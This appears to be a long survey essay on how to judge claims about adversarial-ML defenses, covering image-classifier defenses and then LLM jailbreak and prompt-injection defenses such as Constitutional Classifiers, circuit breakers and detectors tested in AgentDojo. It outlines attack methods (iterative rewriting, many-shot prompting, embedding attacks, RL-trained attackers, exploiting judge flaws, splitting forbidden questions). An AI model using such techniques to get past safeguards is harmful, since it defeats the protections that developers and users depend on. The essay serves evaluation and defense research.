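A decent answer is that anyone can check a pixel budget, whereas a claim that holds only while attackers haven't heard of the defense becomes less relevant once the paper appears. But that answer covers only secrecy about a published method, and doesn't show that a company must always assume an attacker knows its architecture. A company that has kept its architecture secret for years could reasonably ask for tests with and without that assumption.

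Evidence about the attackers a defense is meant to stop can often settle disagreements over its threat model. Someone copying an artist's style has saved the pictures, has plenty of time and can use free software, so a threat model that rules out upscaling would be unrealistic. An eavesdropper on federated learning may see only gradients, and researchers can check this by examining what the participants send. The opening paragraphs of a defense paper usually identify whom the defense should protect, and from whom, so readers can compare the threat model with that purpose.

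Researchers can also cite an attack paper to justify a threat model that the paper used for a different purpose. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested several detectors against an attacker who didn't know a detector was present, to show that some detectors failed even this very weak test. Carlini and colleagues report that the two now regret not making this purpose explicit, and they discourage researchers from citing the paper in support of such a weak threat model.

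### What attackers owe the authors

Attackers also have a duty to stay within the defense's stated threat model, as Carlini and colleagues insist, or to say plainly when they test under a different one, as Athalye and colleagues ask.

Athalye and colleagues did not fully meet this standard with image quilting. They wrote in their abstract that they circumvented the defenses "in the original threat model each paper considers". But Guo and colleagues had defined their grey-box attacker as unaware of the defense, and Athalye and colleagues used an attacker who was fully aware of it. One can defend the abstract by citing broader statements in Guo and colleagues' paper, but readers should not have to compare the two papers to discover the difference. Athalye and colleagues do disclose part of it in the footnote about quilting.

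According to the slides, they also reproduced the original results against the original attacks, published their code and showed their own results to the defenses' authors. Without that last step, readers of the attack paper might never have learned of the replies about quilting and LID. An attack paper could go further and report two figures, one for an attack that meets every stated condition and one for an attack that drops only the disputed condition. If the first attack fails and the second succeeds, readers learn how much of the protection depends on that condition.

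### Four verdicts

A claim is **too vague to judge** if readers can't tell which attackers it covers or what figure the defense is supposed to reach. If the claim is clear and the attack kept to the conditions stated beforehand, a result below that figure means the claim is **refuted**. If the attack broke those conditions, the claim still stands. It is **intact and useful** if the attackers who matter to users would keep to the conditions, or if the claim serves another purpose, such as comparing methods. Otherwise it is **intact but too narrow to matter**.

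The verdict applies to a claim, so one defense can receive several.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input transformations work even if the attacker knows about them | Refuted | Accuracy fell to 0.5% for the strongest version |
| The best transformation eliminates 60% of attacks by people unaware of it | Intact but too narrow | The method is public |
| Quilting may be stronger if its details are secret | Too vague | It names neither the secret nor a figure |
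| LID distinguishes pictures attacked at default settings | Intact but too narrow, as security | An attacker can change the settings |
| InstaHide's encodings hide the private pictures | Refuted | The attack recovered recognizable pictures |
| Glaze usually works against countermeasures | Refuted for the versions tested | Upscaling and similar methods bypassed it |
| Adversarial training on MNIST resists ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 | Intact and useful | The successful attacks used larger changes |

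The verdict in the last row, on the claim by Mądry and colleagues, does not account for the half-point drop under later ℓ∞ attacks. The claim is useful mainly to researchers, who can compare other methods with it. Someone who reads scanned checks would call it too narrow, because their attackers can draw a line through a digit.

The value of the result in the LID row also depends on the reader. Because the result is limited to default settings, it is almost useless to a security engineer. It could still be useful to a researcher who wants to know how standard attacks differ from one another, provided nobody extends it to adversarial examples in general.

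People will disagree most about whether a claim is too vague or refuted, because many papers state their claim narrowly in one place and broadly in another. Charitable readers will choose the narrow version, while readers who relied on the abstract will choose the broad one. Judging the two versions separately, as the table does for input transformations, avoids guessing which one the authors meant and prevents them from publicizing the broad version while defending only the narrow one.

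## Language model defenses, where success itself is disputed

When someone attacks an image classifier, anyone can check whether the change to the image stayed within the allowed limit and whether the resulting label was wrong. Neither check carries over to language models. Two researchers can send the same prompts to the same model and report very different success rates because they count different responses as successes.

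Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the earlier image problems, which are themselves mostly unsolved.

### What gets lost in the move to text

In image attacks, the perturbation budget keeps the altered picture close to the original so that its correct label stays the same. Instructions for building a weapon are harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so a jailbreak prompt has no original that it must resemble. Researchers almost always let the attacker write any prompt.

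Researchers who propose a language model defense therefore can't dismiss an attack by showing that it is too large. Results are also hard to compare, because one attack adds a short string to the request, another takes a long conversation, and a third retrains the model. Retraining makes sense against a language model because the attacker ends up with a model that does what they want. It would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can train one to give wrong answers.

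Having no limit on prompts also allows trivial successes. A user can paste harmful text into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the user already had it. Rando and colleagues point out that there is no common standard for which prompts count as valid attacks.

Judging whether an output is harmful is also harder than checking whether a label is correct. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without the relevant training can't easily tell whether a set of weapon instructions would work.

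Finally, companies change their hosted models and filters, often without announcing it. If an attack worked in March and fails in May, an outsider can't tell whether the March result was a mistake or the company has since fixed the problem. Models with published weights avoid this, since everyone can test the same copy.

Success is less disputed for prompt injection. If the attacker wants an AI agent to send an email to a stranger, a researcher can check whether the agent sent it. Rando and colleagues agree that such goals are often clear, but add that the tests need a realistic environment, which takes a lot of work to build.

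### Five measures of success

| Measure | What counts as a success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refusal | The model doesn't decline | Nonsense counts |
| Judge's verdict | Another language model rates the answer as harmful | The judge makes mistakes, and attackers can exploit them |
| Useful content | The answer would help someone do the harmful thing | Checking it takes expertise |
| Universal jailbreak | One strategy works on most or all requests in a subject | Single leaks don't count |
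| Unauthorized action | An agent carries out the attacker's task | It applies only to agents, usually in simulations |

A defense can fail by one of these measures and succeed by another. Suppose an attack gets replies to 90 of 100 harmful requests, but only five of the replies contain anything useful. The defense has failed by the non-refusal measure but done rather well by the useful-content measure. If each useful reply needed a different prompt, the attacker hasn't found a universal jailbreak either.

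Papers on prompt injection don't all measure success the same way. StruQ is a defense that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data, and its evaluation tested whether an attacker could make the model print a fixed phrase. Printing the phrase is harmless but stands in for more serious disobedience, and a defense could do well against one and badly against the other.

### When the answer has to be useful

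Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The model didn't refuse, but its answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They built an automatic grader, StrongREJECT, that gives credit only for help. A language model reads the request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the grader computes

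score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 3 for being specific and 5 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing but empty answer.

To test the StrongREJECT grader, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers that four models gave to harmful requests under 17 jailbreaks. They compared the median human ratings with scores from several automatic graders, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader that searched for typical refusal phrases overestimated the jailbreaks' success by 0.48 on average. StrongREJECT and the grader from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, each overestimated it by 0.01.

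On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the refusal search also tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people rated them less effective (the two rankings had a correlation of −0.39). Someone who used it to choose attacks for testing a defense would have tended to choose weaker ones.

Souly and colleagues explain this by finding that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Dolphin would have answered anyway, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

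These results don't show that the models are safe, because the best single jailbreak averaged 0.74 on GPT-4o, and an attacker who picked the best of the 37 for each request would have averaged 0.95. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because Souly and colleagues chose requests for which a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour.

A convincing answer can still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained versions of Llama 3.1 to decline mathematics or biology, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. They defined the jailbreak tax as

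tax = (B − J) / B

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answered. A tax of 0 means that the jailbreak recovered the model's full ability.

The original 70-billion-parameter model solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works, reduced that accuracy by about 91%, to roughly 8 correct answers in every 100 that the model gave. Retraining the model to answer again reduced accuracy by almost nothing. The same was true of many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, but it succeeded less than 20% of the time on the biology questions.

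Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a jailbreak works and how much it reduces the model's accuracy, so neither figure can be inferred from the other. The share of requests that an attacker gets answered correctly is the jailbreak's success rate multiplied by the accuracy of the resulting answers. Larger models didn't lose less accuracy. The loss was smaller in a more realistic test, where Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training made it refuse arithmetic problems reworded to be about bombs or drugs. In that test, PAIR and a related method got answers more than 99% of the time, and accuracy fell by at most 26%.

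The two papers disagree about PAIR, though both results could be right. Souly and colleagues list it among the few effective jailbreaks, but it had the highest tax on the mathematics problems. Their grader, StrongREJECT, rewards specific and convincing answers, and a fluent wrong answer can be both. Rewriting a prompt also does more damage to a mathematics problem, where losing one number ruins the answer, than to a request for a persuasive hoax. So the tax on mathematics probably overstates the loss for some kinds of harm, and StrongREJECT probably understates it for others, such as chemistry, where a single wrong step matters.

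### Errors in the judge

Most papers now have a language model decide whether an attack succeeded. If a share s of attacks truly succeed, and the judge flags a share t of the true successes and a share f of the failures, the measured success rate is

m = s·t + (1 − s)·f

If the true attack success rate is s = 1%, and the judge counts t = 90% of successful attacks and f = 10% of failed ones as successes, the measured rate is 10.8%, more than ten times the true rate. As a defense gets stronger, the judge's false positives make up a larger share of its measured failures.

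Repeated attempts make the judge's mistakes a bigger problem. Suppose a defense never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. If those mistakes are independent, an attacker who makes up to 100 attempts at each request, stopping at the first flagged answer, will appear to have broken about 63% of the requests. People therefore need to check the flagged answers, as Hughes and colleagues did for Best-of-N jailbreaking.

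The judge's instructions matter as well as the model behind it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six graders running on the same language model and found that their agreement with people varied substantially. StrongREJECT, which scores refusal and quality separately, did well on both datasets tested. The paper suggests that breaking the question into smaller ones helps a grader tell real help from an answer that only looks compliant.

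Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can also score well by exploiting flaws in the judge. One of their attacks on StruQ raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. The higher score was weak evidence about whether the defense worked. They checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

A judge can also make a defense look stronger than it is. Rando and colleagues describe a defense that screens the model's answers with a filter similar to the judge. In the extreme case, where the two are identical, the filter blocks every answer the judge would flag, so the measured attack success rate is zero however many harmful answers both miss.

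### One strategy for a whole subject

Anthropic, which develops Claude, based its measure in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) on the threat from non-experts who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person needs answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong, so a single leaked answer isn't much use. The paper therefore defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the "vast majority" of queries in a subject and produces highly detailed, specific harmful information.

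The defense adds two classifiers to the model. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. It then offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Graders compared each answer with one from a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and accepted it if it earned at least half as many points for relevant detail.

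About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and they knew how the system was built. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in half as much detail as the unguarded model, though nine answered more than six at that level. No report answered more than five in as much detail as the unguarded model.

Whether anyone found a universal jailbreak depends on how one reads the definition. No one did if the strategy must answer all ten questions, or if it must answer most of them in full detail, which is the claim in the abstract. But Anthropic's follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), restates the definition as a strategy that works on "a majority of target queries". Seven of ten is a majority, so those nine reports would qualify if answers at half detail count.

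Sharma and colleagues suggest in response that many of the high-scoring reports exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by producing very long answers that picked up points. If so, counting the nine would count grading errors. The same argument makes it hard to trust half detail as a measure of danger in either direction.

They also excluded a report of what seemed to be a complete success. A programming error had let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. This broke the system that people were attacking, though arguably not the classifiers, and a company that deployed the system would have had the same leak.

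The version that people attacked for the 2025 result refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it automatically, without a new bounty program. It blocked over 95% of a set of artificial jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack more practical versions. They used eight questions and counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to more than five of them at half detail. A version of the older design, retuned to refuse few requests, had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. Four of the attacks got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. The attacks show that the 2025 result didn't carry over to a system people could use. They don't refute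 that result, which was for a much stricter system.

The new design judges each answer together with the prompt that produced it. It had two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, about half the older design's rate. This is weak evidence of improvement, because at the older rate one would expect about four vulnerabilities in that many queries, and finding only two would not be unusual.

Cunningham and colleagues report that, for a two-stage version that uses less compute, no single jailbreak in the bounty program got the model to answer all the questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. In a footnote, they add that experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system refuses 0.05% of traffic, and in more than 1,700 hours of testing nobody got detailed answers to all eight questions. This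 is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find for the people who tried, but the outside experts' success is a reason not to conclude more than that.

A jailbreak may get a model to answer but make its answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that beat the older classifiers and tried them on hard multiple-choice science questions, which Claude Opus 4 normally gets right 74.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The questions have four options, so 32.3% isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing, and the second attack mostly failed if success means getting useful content.

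### Twelve defenses under stronger attacks

The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested include both jailbreak and prompt injection defenses, and the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Three of the defenses change the prompt, three train the model to resist, four filter text with a separate detector, and two (MELON and Data Sentinel) rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

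They attacked in four ways. The first was a gradient-based attack, which they used only on RPO. The second trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, rewarding it partly for making the target's harmful answer more probable. The third was a search in which a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

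Eight of the defenses were tested in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, files and bookings. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the task the attacker planted. The table gives results for seven of these defenses with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. The fixed attack is a standard one that comes with AgentDojo, and the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario.

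| Defense | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
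| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

The eighth defense, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injections. Its developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The attacks trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against StruQ and Data Sentinel, and almost every time against RPO.

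PIGuard did best, but 71% of attacks still succeeded. Since every attack succeeds on the unprotected agent, this is a partial break by the standards used for image defenses. The figure comes from 80 scenarios, so sampling error alone is about 10 points either way. The agent also completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, down from 74%. PIGuard's advantage may come partly from blocking too much, since a detector that blocked everything would stop every attack along with every task. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the advantage would remain if someone tuned the detector to a tolerable rate of false alarms.

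Results for another agent, GPT-5 Mini, show how a weak test can make a defense look effective when the model itself resists the attack. The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a researcher could add any defense, measure a 0% attack success rate, and report a perfect result. But the search succeeded 75% of the time against the same undefended agent.

With Spotlighting, the search succeeded on GPT-5 Mini 47% of the time, compared with 75% without it. This result doesn't fit well with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that defenses which change the prompt offer no improvement over an undefended model, though the results for Gemini do. The difference on GPT-5 Mini is larger than sampling error would usually produce in 80 scenarios, but the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a lot from run to run, so the gain may be smaller than it looks.

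The search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which someone who plants text in an email wouldn't normally see. A detector's developers could fairly object to the exact percentages for this reason. The objection is less persuasive as a defense of the original claims, because people in the competition also got past every detector they faced, without being told that there was one. However, the competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, which a real attacker often can't.

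Nasr and colleagues report that "none of the 12 defenses is robust," but they left out the kind most likely to withstand the attacks. In defenses such as CaMeL, the agent plans its steps before it reads any untrusted text. Instructions planted in that text can't change the plan, so the attack would be certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios. Nasr and colleagues note that such defenses work only for some kinds of task.

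### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on each of the 29.

The 100% success rate for people counts a combination as broken if anyone broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search had a single run. It is fairer to compare the search with one person who tried all 29 combinations. Three people did, and the best of them succeeded on 75%, while the other two did worse than the search. So a skilled individual was about as good as the search, and the larger gap comes mostly from having many people try. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this problem and expect that more runs would help the search considerably.

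The collective figure, though, is the relevant one for judging whether a defense is broken, because a public system faces everyone who wants to attack it, and one success that others can copy is enough. The comparison also shows that a failed automated attack isn't enough to call a defense robust, since people broke the nine or so combinations on which the automated search failed.

Even deciding whether an agent had carried out the attacker's task required human judgment. The competition's software sometimes graded an attempt wrongly, and Nasr and colleagues had people decide the appeals. They also had to choose whether an attack succeeded only if the agent completed the user's task as well. The competition awarded points only when the agent completed both tasks, since a victim might notice that their own was unfinished, but the paper's main results count an attack as successful if the agent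 completed the attacker's task.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers have faced more kinds of attack than most language model defenses. Zou and colleagues introduced them in June 2024, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, while circuit breakers disrupt the model's internal activity when it begins to produce something harmful. Training pushes the activity on harmful text away from its original state, so that the answer becomes incoherent, and keeps the activity on ordinary text as it was. Because the method targets harmful output rather than particular prompts, Zou and colleagues claimed that it should work even against strong attacks the model had never seen.

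The first attack, by Schwinn and Geisler in July 2024, targeted embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model turns words or word fragments into before processing them. Someone with the model's weights can adjust those numbers directly, following the gradient much as in an attack on an image. Zou and colleagues had tested such attacks and reported low success rates. Schwinn and Geisler made a few simple changes to the attack and reported a 100% success rate. This refutes the original paper's claim about embedding attacks, but it is weaker evidence about how the defense holds up against users of a hosted model, who can only send text.

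*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li et al., August 2024) reports success rates above 70% on HarmBench when people attacked several defenses, including circuit breakers, over the course of a conversation. Previously reported rates against the same defenses were below 10% for automated attacks with a single message. The new results contradict the broader claim that the method holds against unseen attacks, but not the original figures, which came from single-message tests. A claim limited to single messages would have little practical use, since nearly every chat system allows a second message.

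Nasr and colleagues then reached 100% on HarmBench in October 2025 with reinforcement learning. Their attack produced ordinary text and didn't need invented embeddings or a long conversation.

| Date | Attack | What the attacker needed | Result | Within the original claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Changes to embeddings | The weights | 100% | Yes, the original paper tested this kind of attack |
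| August 2024 | Conversations with people | Access to the chat | Above 70% for the group of defenses | Yes for the broad claim, no for the single-message tests |
| December 2024 | Best-of-N jailbreaking | Up to 10,000 queries per request | 52% | Yes, unless one adds a query limit |
| October 2025 | Reinforcement learning | Answers and their probabilities | 100% | Yes |

The last result has a weakness that the image attacks didn't. HarmBench's own classifier helped to score the attempts during training, so the attack could have learned what fools it. Nasr and colleagues' manual checks make it unlikely that this explains a rate of 100%, but they can't show how useful the answers were. Circuit breakers count as completely broken under both the non-refusal measure and the judge's verdict. The extent of the break is less certain under the measure of useful content, because nobody in this series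 of attacks measured the jailbreak tax.

Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses that train against known attacks, and blame their failure on poor generalization to new ones. That diagnosis may not fit, because Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers as an alternative to such training. Rando and colleagues give a different diagnosis, pointing out that researchers once tried to detect attacked images from a network's internal activity, and that newer attacks defeated those detectors too.

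### Is there progress anyway?

Rando and colleagues list four views opposed to their own, one of which is that researchers have finally taken on the right problem. Pixel budgets were always a simplification, and researchers could invent similar ones for text, such as limiting the attacker to a fixed-length prefix, but have mostly preferred to study attackers as they are. This is a good reason not to miss the pixel budget for its own sake, but it doesn't help two researchers find out which of their defenses is better. Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper should state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and that papers of the second kind should address narrow, well-defined problems.

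An attacker can split a forbidden question into several harmless ones and combine the answers, so that no single output is forbidden. This challenges the view that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. The argument for that view is that a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, whereas a classifier must answer "cat" for cats and not for dogs.

Others hold that layers of safeguards may be enough, even if each is imperfect. The Constitutional Classifiers results support this more than Rando and colleagues allow, since the final system apparently forced attackers to spend a great deal of time while refusing very few ordinary users. Rando and colleagues object that outsiders can't properly test complicated and partly secret systems. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system was built, but they left some details out of the paper for security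 reasons, and outsiders can't rerun the experiment on the same version.

The last view is that newer models are harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues' results offer some support. With no defense in place, successful searches took a median of 58 queries against GPT-5 Mini and 14 against the older Llama 3.3, and the search failed on a quarter of the scenarios for GPT-5 Mini. Rando and colleagues accept that models may be improving in the average case but see little improvement in the worst case. The competition results fit their description, because people eventually broke every combination that the search could not. How much the average case matters depends on the harm. A company that wants less spam benefits when most attempts fail, but a single complete set of weapon instructions could do serious harm.

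## How each choice moves the date of the break

Circuit breakers lasted either one month or sixteen, depending on which attack counts as the break. An attack on the model's embeddings reached a 100% success rate in July 2024, a month after the defense appeared. The first known attack to reach 100% with ordinary text came in October 2025. The one-month figure matters for a developer who releases a model's weights, while the sixteen-month figure is more relevant to a company that only lets people send text.

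### Time to circumvention

Time to circumvention is the interval from a defense's publication to the first attack that meets a stated criterion. For a criterion c,

T(c) = (date of the first public attack that meets c) − (start date)

The criterion c has to state how much damage the attack must do, what the attacker may change and know, and what resources the attacker may use. Unlike "broken", "CIFAR-10 accuracy of 10% or less, with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 and full white-box access" is precise enough to give a date. If no public attack has met c yet, we know only that T(c) is longer than the time that has passed so far.

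T(c) doesn't count private attacks, so someone may have beaten the defense earlier. It is also a poor measure of how hard the attack was. Carlini published his break of the honeypot defense 17 months after the defense first appeared, but he spent two and a half hours on it, which he says is not unusual for such attacks. He didn't offer to test the defense until after CCS had accepted the paper, so the 17 months mostly measure how long it took for someone to try.

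### The ordering rule

Suppose every attack that meets criterion c also meets criterion d. The attacks that meet d then include all those that meet c, and possibly others. The earliest attack in the larger group can't be later than the earliest in the smaller one, so if both intervals start on the same day,

T(d) ≤ T(c)

Giving the attacker a larger budget or more access can make the date of the break earlier but never later, because every attack that was allowed before is still allowed. An attack that changes each pixel by at most 4/255 also stays within 8/255, and someone who has a model's weights can still run an attack that uses only the labels it outputs. Requiring more damage can make the date later but never earlier, because an attack that reduces accuracy to 5% has also reduced it below 50%.

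The attacks on circuit breakers show how far the date can move:

| Criterion | First known attack to meet it | Months after June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% success, attacker may change embeddings | July 2024 | 1 |
| Above 50% success, text only, conversations allowed | August 2024 | 2 |
| Above 50% success, text only, no conversations | December 2024 | 6 |
| 100% success, text only, no conversations | October 2025 | 16 |

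Each of the three text-only criteria is harder to meet than the one above it, and each gives a later date. The top two rows can't be ranked by difficulty in this way, because the July attack needed more access but also did more damage. The August result covers several defenses together, so the figure for circuit breakers alone could differ.

Sometimes changing the criterion doesn't move the date. The honeypot defense was claimed to stop two attackers, one who knows the trapdoors' signature and one who doesn't. Carlini notes that standard attacks tend to fall into the trapdoors, so an attacker can estimate the signature by averaging the network's activity over many attacked pictures. He reports that the defense fails against both attackers, so the interval is 17 months whichever attacker the criterion uses.

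The rule about larger budgets is guaranteed to hold only with a fixed threshold. It can fail with the baseline threshold because a larger budget also lowers the baseline's accuracy. The rounding MNIST model of Schott and colleagues did worse than the network of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.3 but better at 0.35. With the baseline threshold and a budget of 0.3, it was therefore broken from the day it appeared, but at 0.35 it was not.

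### A leaderboard that dates every threshold

The most reliable break dates for any image defense come from the *MNIST challenge* (2017), a contest that Mądry and colleagues ran on their own network. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test digits. The organizers checked that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3, so nobody could later dispute whether an attack had stayed within the limit. They then measured the network's accuracy themselves and listed the result with its date.

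Until 19 October 2017, the organizers kept the network's weights secret and released only its architecture and training code. The best attack during that period reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. In November, with the weights public, the organizers ran a standard attack and measured 89.62%. If the defense counts as broken once accuracy falls below 92%, attackers with the weights could break it by November, but attackers without them never did while the contest was open to them.

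With the weights public, accuracy fell slowly. The months in the table run from June 2017, when the paper appeared.

| Accuracy falls below | First entry to achieve this | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 89.3%, the paper's figure | 88.85%, May 2018 | 11 |
| 88.5% | 88.42%, February 2019 | 20 |
| 88.1% | 88.06%, probably February 2020 | 32 |
| 88% | None before the contest closed in May 2022 | More than 59 |

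Changing the criterion by about one percentage point moves the date by at least four years, because accuracy had almost stopped falling and every further tenth of a point took months. For a defense whose accuracy falls from 80% to 0% in one paper, every threshold between those figures gives the same date.

The table includes the word "probably" because the leaderboard dates the 88.06% entry to 29 February 2019, a day that didn't exist. The correct year is probably 2020, which was a leap year. The organizers normally listed an attack only if it beat all earlier ones, and they added four weaker attacks between August 2019 and February 2020. That would be unlikely if the 88.06% entry had already been listed. Using the printed date would make the interval a year too short.

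The matching *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) began in July 2017. Its leaderboard for attackers who have the model's weights opened that December with a standard attack that left the model 47.04% accurate. In a talk at ICML in July 2018, Athalye and colleagues proposed this defense on CIFAR-10 as a challenge for others and said they "were not able to break it at all". On 21 August, Tianhang Zheng submitted an attack that lowered accuracy to 44.71%, below the 45.8% reported in the original paper. By the strict rule, this refuted the paper's claim 14 months after publication, though few people would say the defense broke that day.

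Three days later, Zheng submitted the standard attack again, this time run from ten random starting points. It left 45.21%, also below the paper's figure. Anyone with the weights and enough computing time could have done this months earlier. (The contest networks may be different trained copies from those in the paper, so small gaps between the contest results and the paper's figures prove little.)

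### When to start counting

Athalye and colleagues posted their attacks on the ICLR 2018 defenses on 1 February 2018, after the conference had announced its decisions but before it took place. Thermometer encoding, one of those defenses, had already become public in several steps. ICLR reviews papers in the open, so anyone could read the submissions from about 27 October 2017. Buckman and colleagues prepared slides dated 16 November for a talk at Stanford, and they also presented the method at a NeurIPS workshop in December.

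| Start date | Time until the attack was public | Time until ICML published it (July 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Submission, 27 October 2017 | 97 days | 9 months |
| Stanford talk, 16 November 2017 | 77 days | 8 months |
| Acceptance, 29 January 2018 | 3 days | 6 months |
| Conference opens, 30 April 2018 | −88 days | 3 months |

A defense that had been open to attack for more than three months can accurately be described as both "broken in three days" and "broken three months before it was presented". The three-day figure counts from the acceptance decisions, so it is relevant to judging peer review, since the reviewers had just accepted a claim that was about to fail. It is almost useless for measuring how long the defense withstood attack, because Athalye and colleagues must have done most of their work before the decisions came out.

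The interval could also start when a defense's complete code is released. Athalye and colleagues list only four of the nine defenses as having complete source code available when they wrote, and neither thermometer encoding nor Defense-GAN is among them. They rebuilt the defenses themselves, so the interval for both would be negative, because the break came before the code. That they managed without the code weakens the argument that an earlier start is unfair to attackers, who can't be expected to test what they can't run. A start date that depends on code would also let authors delay it by withholding the code.

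Preprint dates can mislead too. Defense-GAN was submitted to ICLR in October 2017 but appeared on arXiv only in May 2018, three months after the first attack on it. Someone who relied on the arXiv date would conclude that the attack came before the defense.

The release date of the first public version that makes the claim is generally the best start date, because attackers can begin once they can read how the defense works and what its authors promise. If the authors later change the defense, the new version needs its own start date. Sabre's third release, for example, was broken less than a day after its developers finished uploading the code and trained model. Measuring from Sabre's first release would include months before the third existed.

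### When to stop counting

Attackers often tell a defense's authors about an attack before they tell anyone else. Shan and colleagues knew about the attack on their honeypot defense early enough to amend the defense before the final version of their paper. The date of such a private notice is closer to when the attack first worked, but papers rarely give it and nobody else can check it. Waiting for peer review gives a date that others can check, but it added five months to the ICLR 2018 breaks, although the attacks had been public, with code, since February.

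The date of an independent reproduction would be the most convincing end date, but many attacks are never reproduced. Most researchers have little reason to spend weeks repeating a break that the defense's authors have already accepted. Requiring reproduction would leave such defenses officially unbroken for years. It seems better to use the date the attack became public and to note separately whether anyone confirmed it.

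Revisions also complicate the end date. The paper in which Jalal and colleagues reduced Defense-GAN to 3% accuracy first appeared in December 2017, but the result is in a revision from July 2019. Using the paper's original date would put the complete break two months after the ICLR submission and before the partial break by Athalye and colleagues. If an intermediate revision already had the result, the true date is earlier, but it can't be much earlier than July 2018, because Carlini was still presenting Defense-GAN as an open challenge at ICML that month.

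Athalye and colleagues say that the team behind the December 2017 paper had independently developed a defense nearly identical to Defense-GAN and found it vulnerable to adversarial pictures made by the generator itself. If the paper's first version already included that finding, the principle behind Defense-GAN failed in public about a month before its developers learned that ICLR had accepted their paper.

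The evidence against thermometer encoding may have appeared in the same paper as the claim. Buckman and colleagues also tested their thermometer-encoded model on pictures made to fool an ordinary adversarially trained network. Athalye and colleagues point out that these pictures reduced the thermometer-encoded model's accuracy to 67%, below the 80% it kept under the white-box attack. A white-box attacker could have used the same pictures, so white-box accuracy could not have been above 67%. By the strict rule, the paper's own results refute its claim, and T is zero. If the aim is to measure how long a defense survived other people's attacks, it makes more sense to count only attacks from later work.

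### Six defenses and four columns

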